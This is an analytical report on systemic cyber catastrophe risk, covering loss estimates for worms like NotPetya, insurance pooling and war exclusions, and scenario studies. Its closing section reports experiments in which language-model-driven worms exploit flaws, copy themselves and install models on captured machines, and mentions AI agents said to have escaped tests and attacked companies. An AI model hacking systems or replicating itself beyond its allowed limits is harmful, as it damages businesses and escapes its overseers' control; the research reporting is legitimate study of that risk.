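
### Where the figures come from

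The estimates on this list are much less reliable than the calculations suggest. Halstead and Righetti object that the figures from before 2009 have no stated method, and they note that estimates for SoBig range from $500 million to $30 billion. Events from before 2009 make up 93% of the total.

Johansmeyer acknowledges most of this, calling his method imperfect and subjective. He excluded outliers using his own judgement. His 93 estimates come from 20 sources, eight of which are popular articles about the worst computer viruses. Ten of the events have only one estimate, or several identical ones that may come from the same original. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He chose $1 billion, which he calls "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

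Johansmeyer is less convincing about mi2g, a security consultancy whose estimates guided his choice of loss figures for several older worms, including SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen. These four make up 57% of the total. The firm published no method, and critics accused it of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Johansmeyer suggests that this criticism may be the best sign of the firm's credibility. That is a strange argument, because experts attack bad work as well as good, and nobody can tell which this was without seeing the method.

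Some of his choices lower the total and others raise it. He put MOVEit at $1 billion because of what insurers told him, far below the published estimates of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion. But he dismissed the FBI's figure of $80 million for Melissa, an email worm of 1999, and used $1.3 billion instead. He also argues that security firms and publishers have reason to exaggerate, so the true losses may be smaller than his list suggests. He takes this as support for his view that the economy can absorb such events.

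The paper also contains some numerical slips. Its totals for four groups of events add up to $377.9 billion, about $22 billion more than the sum of the individual losses. It lists Nimda's loss before adjusting for inflation as $1.5 billion in one place and $1.1 billion in another. The inflation-adjusted figure of $3.1 billion matches the larger number, so this slip doesn't affect the tail index estimates above.

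Errors in individual figures affect the tail index less than the total, because the Hill estimator uses logarithms. If SoBig cost $500 million at the time (about $1 billion in 2025 dollars), the total would fall by a fifth, but the index estimated from losses above $0.8 billion would rise only from 0.50 to 0.54. Dividing the figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen by ten would halve the total to $173 billion and raise the index to 0.61. The choice of threshold and the missing events are bigger problems for the index than errors in the cost of any one worm.

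Another option is to drop the older events. That leaves seven events, all after 2008, with a combined loss of about $24 billion, over half of it from NotPetya. Their estimated index is 1.04, with a 95% range from about 0.3 to 1.8. The sources for these events are generally better, but seven losses are too few to show whether the mean is finite, and only two of the seven events, WannaCry and NotPetya, were worms.

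## Why insurers fear many claims at once

Insurers have to price cyber cover without knowing how likely extreme losses are. They can manage this if their customers' losses are unrelated, because high and low losses mostly cancel out in a large group. But a worm can cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

### Independent and correlated losses

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 2% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects 20 claims, or $20 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, and total losses exceed $35 million less than once in 1,000 years.

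Now suppose that ordinary incidents cause only 17 of the 20 expected claims. The other three come from a worm that appears in one year out of 100 and hits an average of 300 firms when it does. The correlation between any two firms' losses is only about 0.05, but the insurer owes around $317 million in a year when the worm appears.

| | Independent losses | With the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly total | $20 million | $20 million |
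| Standard deviation | $4.4 million | $30 million |
| Total exceeded about once in 1,000 years | $35 million | $340 million |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 22% | 151% |
| The same share with 100,000 firms | 2% | 149% |

Signing up more customers helps only if their losses are independent. If σ is the standard deviation of one firm's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two firms, the standard deviation of the average loss across n firms is

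σ·√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)·ρ)

If ρ is zero, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. Otherwise it never falls below σ√ρ. The insurer exposed to the worm needs about ten times as much money to survive its worst year in 1,000, and the investors who provide that money expect a return. Its cover therefore costs more, even though expected claims are the same.

When many cyber claims arrive at once, the shared cause is usually software. Craig Dunn of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*, explains that a property insurer can avoid covering too many buildings in one region. Spreading cyber customers across the world helps much less, because many of them run Windows and rent computing from the same few cloud companies.

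### When pooling makes things worse

If losses have an infinite mean, pooling them may not reduce risk, even when they are independent. Suppose ten firms, each facing losses with a tail index of 0.7, agree to share all losses equally. A firm's share passes $100 million only if the total passes $1 billion, which nearly always means that a single firm lost that much. Such a loss is one-fifth as likely as one above $100 million, but any of the ten firms could suffer it. Each firm is therefore about twice as likely to pay more than $100 million as it would be on its own.

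For very large amounts, pooling 1,000 firms makes this about eight times as likely. If the tail index were 1.5, the same pool would make it about one-thirtieth as likely.

Chen and colleagues build on a proof that pooling independent power-law losses with an index of 1 or less raises the chance of exceeding any given threshold. They show that a similar result holds for losses with a high enough upper limit. An insurer can avoid the problem by capping each policy at a modest sum, but its customers then bear the rest of any large loss.

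They also find that firms with such losses can gain by passing them to outsiders who have none of their own and tolerate risk better. This is a reason to use reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or to sell the risk to investors.

### What NotPetya cost insurers

In July 2019 PCS, the unit of the data company Verisk that estimates insurers' catastrophe losses, put the insured loss from NotPetya at over $3 billion. According to Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, two companies accounted for more than 80% of that loss, and the rest was comparable to the loss from a bad hailstorm in one American state. WannaCry cost insurers only $50 million to $60 million. PCS's estimates of the two worms' economic losses differ by a factor of 2.5, so the insured losses greatly exaggerate the difference in economic harm.

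About 85% of NotPetya's insured loss fell on property policies that insurers had not sold as cyber cover, an exposure they call "silent cyber". *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (Evans, 2018) reports that Merck accounted for $2 billion. The trade publication Artemis lists three other losses of more than $100 million each, about $1 billion together, and puts the total near $3.3 billion. Four companies therefore accounted for roughly nine tenths of the insured loss. NotPetya was very expensive for insurers, but it did not bring the simultaneous claims from thousands of customers that they fear most.

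The Merck figure may be too high. It includes a loss of $1.75 billion, which is the combined limit of Merck's property policies, but Merck claimed $1.4 billion. "Silent" also describes those policies poorly, because they expressly counted the corruption of data and software as physical damage.

### Merck and Mondelez

Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Merck, which had 26 policies with a deductible of $150 million, sued in 2018. Several insurers settled, but eight were still contesting $699 million by the time of the appeal.

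Merck's insurers argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, rejected this in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges found that this one required military action. An attack on civilian accounting software didn't qualify, so the judges did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible. They also declined to say which cyberattacks would qualify.

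The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential.

Mondelez had claimed $100 million from Zurich under a property policy, after losing 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. Zurich relied on a similar exclusion, and the two companies settled in 2022, also on undisclosed terms. Nobody outside these settlements knows how much of NotPetya's insured loss the insurers paid.

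### Excluding state-backed attacks

From March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many separate syndicates sell insurance, required every standalone cyber policy sold there to exclude certain losses because of the risk of state-backed attacks. According to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, policies must at least exclude losses from war and losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. They must also explain how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible.

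The rule allows insurers to cover some state-backed attacks. S&P Global reported in August 2023 that only one of the market's model clauses excluded every such attack. Under some of the others, an American company hit by an attack that crippled Ukraine could claim for its losses in America if the attack was not part of a war.

*State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) tightened Lloyd's rules on war. Since January 2025, ordinary policies at Lloyd's have not been allowed to cover attacks that form part of a conventional war, even for damage in countries that are not fighting. Syndicates can offer this only as separate, explicit cover. If NotPetya happened again, a company like Merck might have to argue about whether Russia and Ukraine were at war at the time.

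The new clauses are largely untested. Establishing who launched an attack can take months, but the victims need money at once. Simmons & Simmons add that many insurers outside Lloyd's still use war exclusions from before the Second World War.

A bigger gap is that these exclusions depend on who attacked, not only on how much damage the attack did. Turk acknowledges that state-backed attacks are not the only source of systemic risk. Criminals could release a worm that hits just as many customers, or an AI agent could do so by accident, and an exclusion for state-backed attacks would not protect insurers from the resulting claims.

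Some insurers have therefore considered limiting what they pay for any "widespread event", whatever its cause. Laux and Bole, in *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, estimate that the strictest wording would cut American insurers' once-in-a-century loss by 55% to 65%. Their employer, CyberCube, sells the model behind that estimate. Such a clause shifts losses from insurers to victims without reducing the total economic damage.

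### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The update reached so many machines at once because their owners had all given the same company permission to change their software. No attacker was involved, and the update did not copy itself from one machine to another.

Estimates of the outage's cost differ widely. The analytics firm Parametrix put it at $5.4 billion, and Cyence at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, prefers Cyence's figure, partly because Parametrix's would make the outage costlier than WannaCry. But his WannaCry figure also comes from Cyence, so the comparison is only weak support. He also relies on private conversations with insurers, who told him that economic losses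 were not far above insured ones.

*A Theory to Quantitatively Estimate and Bound Systemic Cyber Risk* (Pal, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the $5.4 billion as direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, excluding Microsoft. If that is right, the worldwide loss was higher. Pal, Duan and colleagues expect insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, which conflicts with what insurers told Johansmeyer. Early estimates of the total insured loss ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion.

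The outage was a fairly mild case of correlated losses because the update did not destroy data and CrowdStrike wanted to help its customers recover. A wiper sent through the same channel could have done far more damage.

### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Primary insurers passed on about 44% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2024, according to S&P figures in Jain (2025), *Pressures for cyber re/insurers in mature markets*. This moves the risk of many claims at once to companies with more capital, but many insurers use the same reinsurers, so losses from a large enough worm would reach the reinsurers too.

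*The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024) found that a shortage of capital limits how much cyber cover American insurers sell. A 2017 tax reform made it more expensive for them to pass risk to foreign companies in their own group. Over the next three years, growth in cyber premiums at the affected insurers fell by 14% to 30% relative to the others. Other types of insurance showed no significant effect.

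Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up a sum that the insurer can keep if a specified disaster happens, and they earn extra interest for taking this risk. The insurer Beazley arranged the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023. It was worth $45 million, about 1.5% of what NotPetya cost insurers.

A bond can pay out based on the insurer's own claims or on the losses of the whole industry. Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about the PCS Global Cyber Index Suite* promotes its index for bonds based on industry losses. Investors had been slow to take on cyber risk because it had little history to study and lawsuits might tie up their money for years. For example, FedEx shareholders sued over the effects of NotPetya two years after the attack, and PCS calculated that the lawsuit could add more than 30% to the insured loss.

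### Prices and AI since 2025

Swiss Re expects insurers to collect $16.4 billion in cyber premiums worldwide in 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026). A fully insured loss of $10 billion would use up about 60% of that.

Cyber insurance prices fell while threats grew. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* attributes the fall to plentiful capital and strong competition, and notes that insurers remained broadly profitable. *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that American prices have levelled off and that S&P thinks they could rise in the second half of 2027.

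Insurers have begun to respond to AI, mostly by reconsidering the wording of their policies. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among those reviewing their policies after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real companies (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). One question is whether an AI system that acts without direct instructions counts as an attacker under the usual definitions.

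*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the largest group of insurers neither explicitly covers nor explicitly excludes AI losses. A few offer specific cover. Others can use standard exclusions for harm caused by generative AI, available since January 2026, but RAND has no data on how many do. Property insurers were similarly silent about cyberattacks before NotPetya.

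Risk modellers are changing their methods too. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, proposes a framework for CyberCube with six families of AI-related events. RAND lists ways AI could cause many claims at once, including a flaw shared by many AI systems, the failure of a model that many firms depend on, and faster versions of existing attacks. Swiss Re thinks AI mainly amplifies familiar risks.

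Recent claims data don't show whether AI makes losses more correlated. The broker Marsh has seen a sharp rise in reported incidents, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). But if these are separate attacks on separate firms, insurers can charge more to cover them.

### What prices and exclusions reveal about the tail

Insurers may charge high prices because they fear losses they have not yet seen. Eling and colleagues found that, from 2015 to 2022, the median American insurer collected $2.29 in premiums on standalone cyber policies for every dollar of claims and legal defence costs. For comparable liability insurance, the figure was $1.09. If the whole difference were meant to cover rare disasters, those disasters would account for about half of expected cyber losses. The actual share is probably lower, because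 insurers also charge for uncertainty and the cost of capital.

Falling prices are weak evidence that very large losses are unlikely. In the example of 1,000 firms, an insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without the worm. Its claims over those years would average $17 million a year, compared with a long-run average of $20 million when the worm is included. A competitor who set prices from that ten-year record could undercut an insurer that still charged for the worm, and it could take a long time for the mistake to become obvious.

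The price of a catastrophe bond is more informative than an exclusion because it refers to a specified event. If investors accept an extra 10% a year for the risk of losing everything, they presumably think the yearly chance of that is below about one in ten. Exclusions show only which losses insurers don't want to carry, perhaps because the losses are likely, but perhaps just because nobody can estimate them.

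These signals provide little information about the most extreme losses. Policy limits cap what an insurer owes, and its shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. If claims of $10 billion would bankrupt an insurer, it has little financial reason to work out how much more likely they are than claims of $100 billion.

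## Whether cyber losses have a ceiling

The total value of everything that could be lost is too high a ceiling to be useful in planning. Johansmeyer, who compiled the list of 24 large cyber events, argues that the practical limit is far lower. He suspects that the worst has already happened and that the economy absorbed it. Other researchers have described attacks that would cost from $50 billion to $3.5 trillion.

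### The case for a low ceiling

In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024), Johansmeyer argues mainly that people can reverse most of the damage from a cyberattack without rebuilding anything. He compares two power cuts. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. In 2021 Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, because crews had to replace the 5,261 transformers and more than 22,000 poles it destroyed. Ida's power cut was at least 130 times larger in person-hours. He thinks quick recovery has put an upper limit on what cyberattacks can cost.

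The loss totals fit this view. Johansmeyer's 2024 article counts 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, costing $310 billion. Natural disasters between 1998 and 2021 cost about $4.3 trillion, nearly 14 times as much. His longer list of 24 events totals $356 billion, only slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024. Wide reach doesn't seem to make up for the lack of physical damage. By his figures, WannaCry reached about 150 countries and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian mainly hit Florida and the Carolinas and cost about $100 billion.

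Cyber losses have also fallen. Events from 1998 to 2004 account for 82% of the total on Johansmeyer's list, and no event since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. In 2017 two states released destructive worms within seven weeks of each other, at a combined cost of $18.3 billion. He treats that year as roughly the extreme case for the future. He estimates that four more events in 2023 and 2024 cost $5.7 billion combined.

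This is good evidence that the world economy can absorb cyber losses as large as those so far. It is much weaker evidence of a ceiling, because the record could easily look the same even if trillion-dollar losses were possible. If the tail index were 0.5, the lowest estimate from his list, one event in 35 would cost more than $1 trillion, and there would still be an even chance that none of the 24 events did.

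His own figures also imply that any ceiling is fairly high. He puts the cost of the SoBig worm at $37 billion in 2003, just under 0.1% of that year's world output. The same share of today's output would be more than $110 billion. Unless the SoBig estimate is far too high, a single worm can do several times as much damage as WannaCry and NotPetya combined.

### Why losses fell after 2004

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Nine of the first 17 events on the list cost more than the average, compared with none of the last seven. If an event's cost were unrelated to its date, the probability of all nine being among the first 17 would be about 2%.

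Bad data could explain much of the decline. Halstead and Righetti note that Johansmeyer, in earlier work, chose the higher figure when sources disagreed, partly to show that even high estimates were manageable. That choice is sensible for arguing that society can absorb the losses, but it exaggerates the decline because the least reliable figures are also the oldest. On Johansmeyer's list, the average yearly loss fell from $42 billion in 1998–2004 to $1.5 billion in 2009–2024. If the early figures are ten times too high, it fell only from $4.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

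A fixed ceiling can't explain a fall of either size. It would limit how high losses could rise, but it wouldn't make them shrink, especially as businesses came to depend more on computers. Johansmeyer himself attributes the fall to the "maturity" of the internet as both an economic environment and a security priority, which is closer to saying that defences improved.

There is fair evidence that they did. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users whom WannaCry had infected, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts contacting many others, even if the worm uses an unknown flaw. Patching also seems to have become faster. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, owners patched 80% of servers within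 ten days and over 92% within 23, although the ongoing attacks presumably made them hurry.

The highest bounty one broker offered for an exploit rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. Halstead and Righetti take this as a sign that powerful exploits have become harder to find, but they acknowledge that the bounty may also have risen because buyers can make more money from them.

Criminals have changed their methods too. WannaCry's makers infected hundreds of thousands of machines and collected about $140,000, whereas someone who wants a ransom can negotiate with a single company that is able to pay. Halstead and Righetti think criminal groups would now generally prefer targeted attacks to worms. Johansmeyer's list leaves out attacks on single victims, such as the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which Johansmeyer says cost $1.4 billion. If criminals moved from worms to extorting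 one company at a time, recorded catastrophe losses would fall even if cybercrime as a whole cost more.

The leak of the NSA's tools in 2017 is the closest thing to a test of these two explanations. Two very damaging worms followed within about ten weeks, which suggests that a lack of good exploits had been holding attackers back. But states released both worms, and no criminal gang or lone hacker launched a comparable one with the same tools. Halstead and Righetti point out, however, that patches would have closed the opportunity within about three months. Better defence and changed motives probably both contributed.

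Neither of these is a permanent limit. Defences hold only as long as attackers' tools, including AI, don't overtake them. A preference for targeted extortion restrains only people who want money, not a government at war or someone who simply wants to cause destruction.

### How much worse 2017 could have been

Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused about $100 billion in damage, roughly seven to ten times what they actually cost. They reach this figure by making four rough calculations and discounting the highest results.

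The first calculation assumes that WannaCry kept doubling every 1.2 hours and that each infection cost the same. Two more hours of growth would have raised the loss to $6 billion, and thirteen more hours would have raised it to $3.9 trillion. By then, the worm would have infected all of the roughly 400 million computers that could have been vulnerable if nobody had patched. On the logistic curve, however, it would have infected only about half of them in that time, even if no owners had disconnected their machines.

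A second calculation starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost his country 0.5% of GDP. Applying the same share to world GDP gives $408 billion, a figure no more reliable than the minister's guess.

The third starts from a Ukrainian official's statement that the worm destroyed 5% of the country's computers. The same share worldwide would be 100 million machines. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of replacing them at $25 billion, but at their assumed price of $500 each it would be $50 billion. Both figures leave out lost business, which made up most of the damage in 2017.

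Their fourth source is a set of worm scenarios from Lloyd's, with losses of $85 billion to $193 billion.

Halstead and Righetti give two reasons for choosing an estimate near the lower end of these results. Owners would have had time to disconnect and patch their machines during a longer outbreak. Damage also might not grow in proportion to infections, because a company may have to stop work once a tenth of its computers fail, and losing the rest would add little. They describe their adjustment for this second reason as a subjective guess. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, since better security makes a repeat of 2017 harder.

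Their $100 billion estimate is therefore a judgement about what is plausible, and the calculations don't rule out a larger loss. The estimate does show that the actual cost of the 2017 worms is a poor guide to the most they could have cost.

### Attack scenarios and their assumptions

Scenario studies estimate what an imagined attack would cost. This avoids relying on the short and unreliable record of past losses, but the result depends on what the researchers assume about the attack and the recovery.

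In an early estimate, published in 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley put the damage a worst-case worm could do in the United States at $50 billion. They assumed that a state with considerable resources attacked services found on a great many Windows computers, trying to do as much economic damage as possible (Redmond Channel Partner, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, 2004).

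The Lloyd's report *Business Blackout* (2015), produced with the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack on the American power grid that leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without electricity. It estimates the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In the basic scenario, hackers physically damage 50 generators. *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion*, in Lincoln Daily News, reports that the extreme version disables 100 generators and that the totals cover five years of losses.

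Most of the cost in this scenario comes from effects that outlast the blackout or spread beyond it. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (Lloyd's, 2015) gives the affected regions' output as $4.97 trillion a year and assumes they lose between 13.5% and 49.4% of their electricity over 30 days. If output fell in the same proportion, the loss would be about $55 billion in the mildest version and $200 billion in the worst. The published figures are four to five times as high. They could be right, since a factory may lose a whole day's production to a short power cut, but the gap means the trillion-dollar figure depends heavily on assumptions about how the economy recovers.

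Lloyd's judged the attack to be within the once-in-200-years range that insurers should prepare for. The outage statistics in the appendix can't support that judgement. They include a thunderstorm in July 2012 that supposedly removed 330,000 megawatts of capacity in one region, although peak demand in that region and its neighbour together was about 194,000. Even accurate storm statistics would be very weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

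Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report* also disputes how the attack would work, because the weakness the attack relies on is a physical gap in the grid's protection, not malware. This objection affects how likely the scenario is, but not what such a blackout would cost. Lloyd's itself called the scenario extreme and unlikely, and said it was not a prediction.

The "Bashe" scenarios of 2019, which Halstead and Righetti used, are closer to the worms of 2017. They come from the Cyber Risk Management project, which involved Lloyd's. After an employee opens an infected email, the worm spreads through the company's network and sends itself to everyone in the address books it finds. It reaches 250,000 companies in the mildest version and 613,000 in the worst, and encrypts about 15% of the computers at a typical victim. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global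 Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* says the infections take 24 hours.

In the worst version, the $193 billion loss includes $112 billion in lost productivity and consumption at the infected companies, $60 billion in indirect losses at other firms, $18 billion in cleanup costs, and only $2 billion in ransoms. The total is about $2,600 per infected computer, far below the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti estimate for NotPetya. At $17,000 each, the same 73 million infections would cost more than $1.2 trillion.

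The assumed spread within companies may also be too low. Halstead and Righetti cite reports that NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and all the Windows systems in an American hospital network, and that WannaCry infected 90% of systems at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica. But these are some of the worst cases, and the extra infections would matter less if each company had already stopped work.

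By far the largest estimate comes from a 2023 Lloyd's study of a hypothetical broad attack on the financial system that disrupts payments around the world. It puts global losses at $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer finds this implausible because it is more than ten times the cost of all the cyber catastrophes he had recorded and over 80% of what natural disasters cost in more than two decades. But he doesn't examine how long payments would fail or how slowly trade would recover, and the estimate depends on both. Past worms never stopped the world's payments, so their cost is a weak reason to reject the estimate.

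In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling describes running six attack scenarios through a single model, which he built with Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco, to make their losses easier to compare. The model starts with a fall in one industry's capacity, calculates the effect on industries that depend on it, and lets each recover at its own speed. The costliest attack, on American hospitals, causes a loss of $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion, depending mainly on how severe the disruption is and how long the hospitals take to recover. A simultaneous failure across several industries costs $24.2 billion to $47.1 billion.

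Some of the model's figures look low. Its highest estimate for the cost of a major cloud provider's failure in the United States is $1.26 billion, but the CrowdStrike outage, which destroyed no data, probably cost more than that worldwide.

The losses are easier to judge as a share of GDP. A loss of 0.2% would be hard to notice in a country's economic statistics, while 2% is about a normal year's growth in a rich country. The table compares each total with one year's GDP, although the blackout and payments totals cover five years.

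| Scenario | Estimated loss | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case Windows worm, 2004 | $50 billion | 0.4% of US |
| Attack on American hospitals | $6 billion to $62 billion | 0.03% to 0.3% of US |
| Worst-case versions of the 2017 worms | about $100 billion | 0.1% of world |
| Bashe email worm | $85 billion to $193 billion | 0.1% to 0.2% of world |
| American blackout | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | 1.3% to over 5% of US |
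| Attack on global payments | $3.5 trillion | 3.3% of world |

All the worm scenarios are near or below the bottom of the 0.2% to 2% range. Only the blackout and the attack on payments go above it, and both disable a service that almost every business needs. A worm that mainly wipes office computers would have to be much worse than any of these studies assume to cost 2% of world output. A loss that is small worldwide could still badly hurt one country. If the finance minister was right, NotPetya cost Ukraine 0.5% of its GDP but cost the world only about 0.01% of its output.

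### When recovery is slow

The reversibility argument applies to data and machines, but not to the working time lost before they are restored. Johansmeyer agrees that the cost of an attack depends largely on how long systems stay down, so his ceiling depends on recovery staying quick in a much larger attack.

Downtime might grow faster than the number of disabled machines, because firms would compete for the same technicians and spare equipment. Suppose the technicians in a region can restore 10,000 machines a day. If a worm disables 100,000, the average machine is out of use for five days, and the region loses 500,000 machine-days. If it disables a million, the average wait is 50 days and the region loses 50 million machine-days, which is a hundred times as much downtime from ten times as many failures.

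Real recovery would go better than that, since firms would restore their most important machines first and could reuse one another's methods. But each additional company that needs help still makes the others wait longer, which works against Halstead and Righetti's argument that damage grows more slowly than infections. They are probably right about additional infections inside a company that has already stopped work.

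Customers would also have fewer alternative suppliers. After NotPetya, firms with several suppliers in the affected industry lost nothing on average because they could buy elsewhere. A worm that hit most of an industry at once would remove that option. Hurricanes leave most of a country's suppliers and repair crews unharmed, so the natural disasters in Johansmeyer's comparison aren't evidence about such a case either.

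Some data can't be restored. NotPetya nearly wiped out all of Maersk's data, according to an account that Halstead and Righetti cite. One backup of the servers that controlled access to the company's network survived in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. Maersk's ten-day recovery, often cited as a model of how quickly a company can rebuild, therefore depended partly on luck.

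The Bashe scenarios don't capture this risk well. In the worst version, the worm also deletes backup files, which should make recovery slower and more expensive. Yet the loss per infected company is about $315,000, almost exactly the same as in the version where backups survive. The total is higher because more companies are infected, so the study is of little use for estimating the cost of irreversible damage.

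Physical damage is a clearer exception. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges, and the generators in the Lloyd's blackout scenario would need repair or replacement, as did the transformers that Hurricane Ida brought down. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 was quickly reversed, but other attacks on a grid might not be, particularly if the attackers aimed to break equipment and not just switch it off.

In hospitals, even a short disruption can do permanent harm. A hospital can restore its records after three weeks, but some patients may have died in the meantime. Eling's model measures lost output, so those deaths would not appear in its $62 billion estimate.

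## What AI changes in the spread of malware

Better defences and faster patching probably help explain why no recent worm has matched the biggest ones of 2003 and 2004. They may be less effective against an AI-driven worm, which isn't limited to a fixed set of exploits. Experiments in 2026 showed that such a worm can spread between test machines with known flaws and no active defences. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of one spreading outside a laboratory, so claims about how well it would spread on the real internet are extrapolations.

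### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, ran their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network imitated a company's, with servers, workstations and smart devices, and the researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine. The worm used a freely downloadable language model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

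On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chains of infection reached seven generations. The paper gives the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but they are 70% of it. The 73.8% appears to be the share of correctly identified flaws that the worm exploited.

Attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable technique but written faulty code. The worm made up for this through repeated attempts, since each new copy could attack machines that earlier copies had failed to take over. If attempts were independent, four attempts would produce at least one success 90% of the time. The worm still failed to take over 30% of the machines in a week, so some were probably much harder to compromise than others.

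Earlier evaluators had dismissed models this small as too weak to be dangerous. Guan and colleagues think those models mainly lacked technical information, which the software around the model can supply. If so, testing a model on its own can seriously understate what it could do as part of a well-designed worm.

The test network was an easy target. It had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall, and any machine could contact any other, which the researchers call a worst case. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic barriers between parts of a network would substantially limit the worm's reach. But they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a real attacker would presumably want. Outside experts were divided on how alarming the result is (Page 2026, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*).

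### A larger vulnerable population

AI's most important effect is probably on the number of machines a worm can infect. Suppose that ten different flaws each affect 5% of machines, independently of one another. A worm that can exploit only one flaw can infect 5% of machines, but a worm that can exploit all ten can infect the 40% that have at least one. If it finds victims by contacting machines at random, it also finds them eight times as fast.

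A single patch is much less useful against a worm that can exploit several flaws. If every owner patched one of the ten flaws, a worm that relied on that flaw could no longer spread, but a worm that could use any of the ten could still infect 37% of machines.

The Toronto worm did about as well against weaknesses such as default passwords and misconfigured software (an average success rate of 55%) as against catalogued software flaws (52%). Vendors cannot patch a reused password. These weaknesses also differ from one machine to the next, so the makers of older worms could not easily write a fixed exploit for them.

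But the experiment doesn't show how many machines on the real internet would be vulnerable. Every machine in it had a flaw, so it measures how often the worm could exploit a flaw that was there. Extrapolating from 20.4 out of 33 machines to the world's computers would require knowing how many have a flaw the worm could exploit, and how often their other defences would stop it.

### Cost and computing power

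As with older worms, each extra infection costs the maker of an AI-driven worm almost nothing. Tailoring an attack to a particular target used to be expensive because it took skilled people, so attackers mostly reserved it for valuable targets. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the Toronto project, says in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that an AI-driven worm would remove this limit. Even a thermostat with no interesting data would be worth attacking as a way into something else.

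Unlike Slammer and WannaCry, an AI-driven worm needs a computer that can run its model. Only five of the 33 Toronto machines had this role, and copies of the worm on the others sent their queries to a machine that could run the model. In the main runs, the researchers supplied the model from a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured machine and started a new copy there in 22 of 32 attempts.

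Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade, an AI safety research group, studied this step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told language models to break into a server, copy a complete model onto it and run the copy. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. The Qwen models in the table are free to download, and the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

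| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
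| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |

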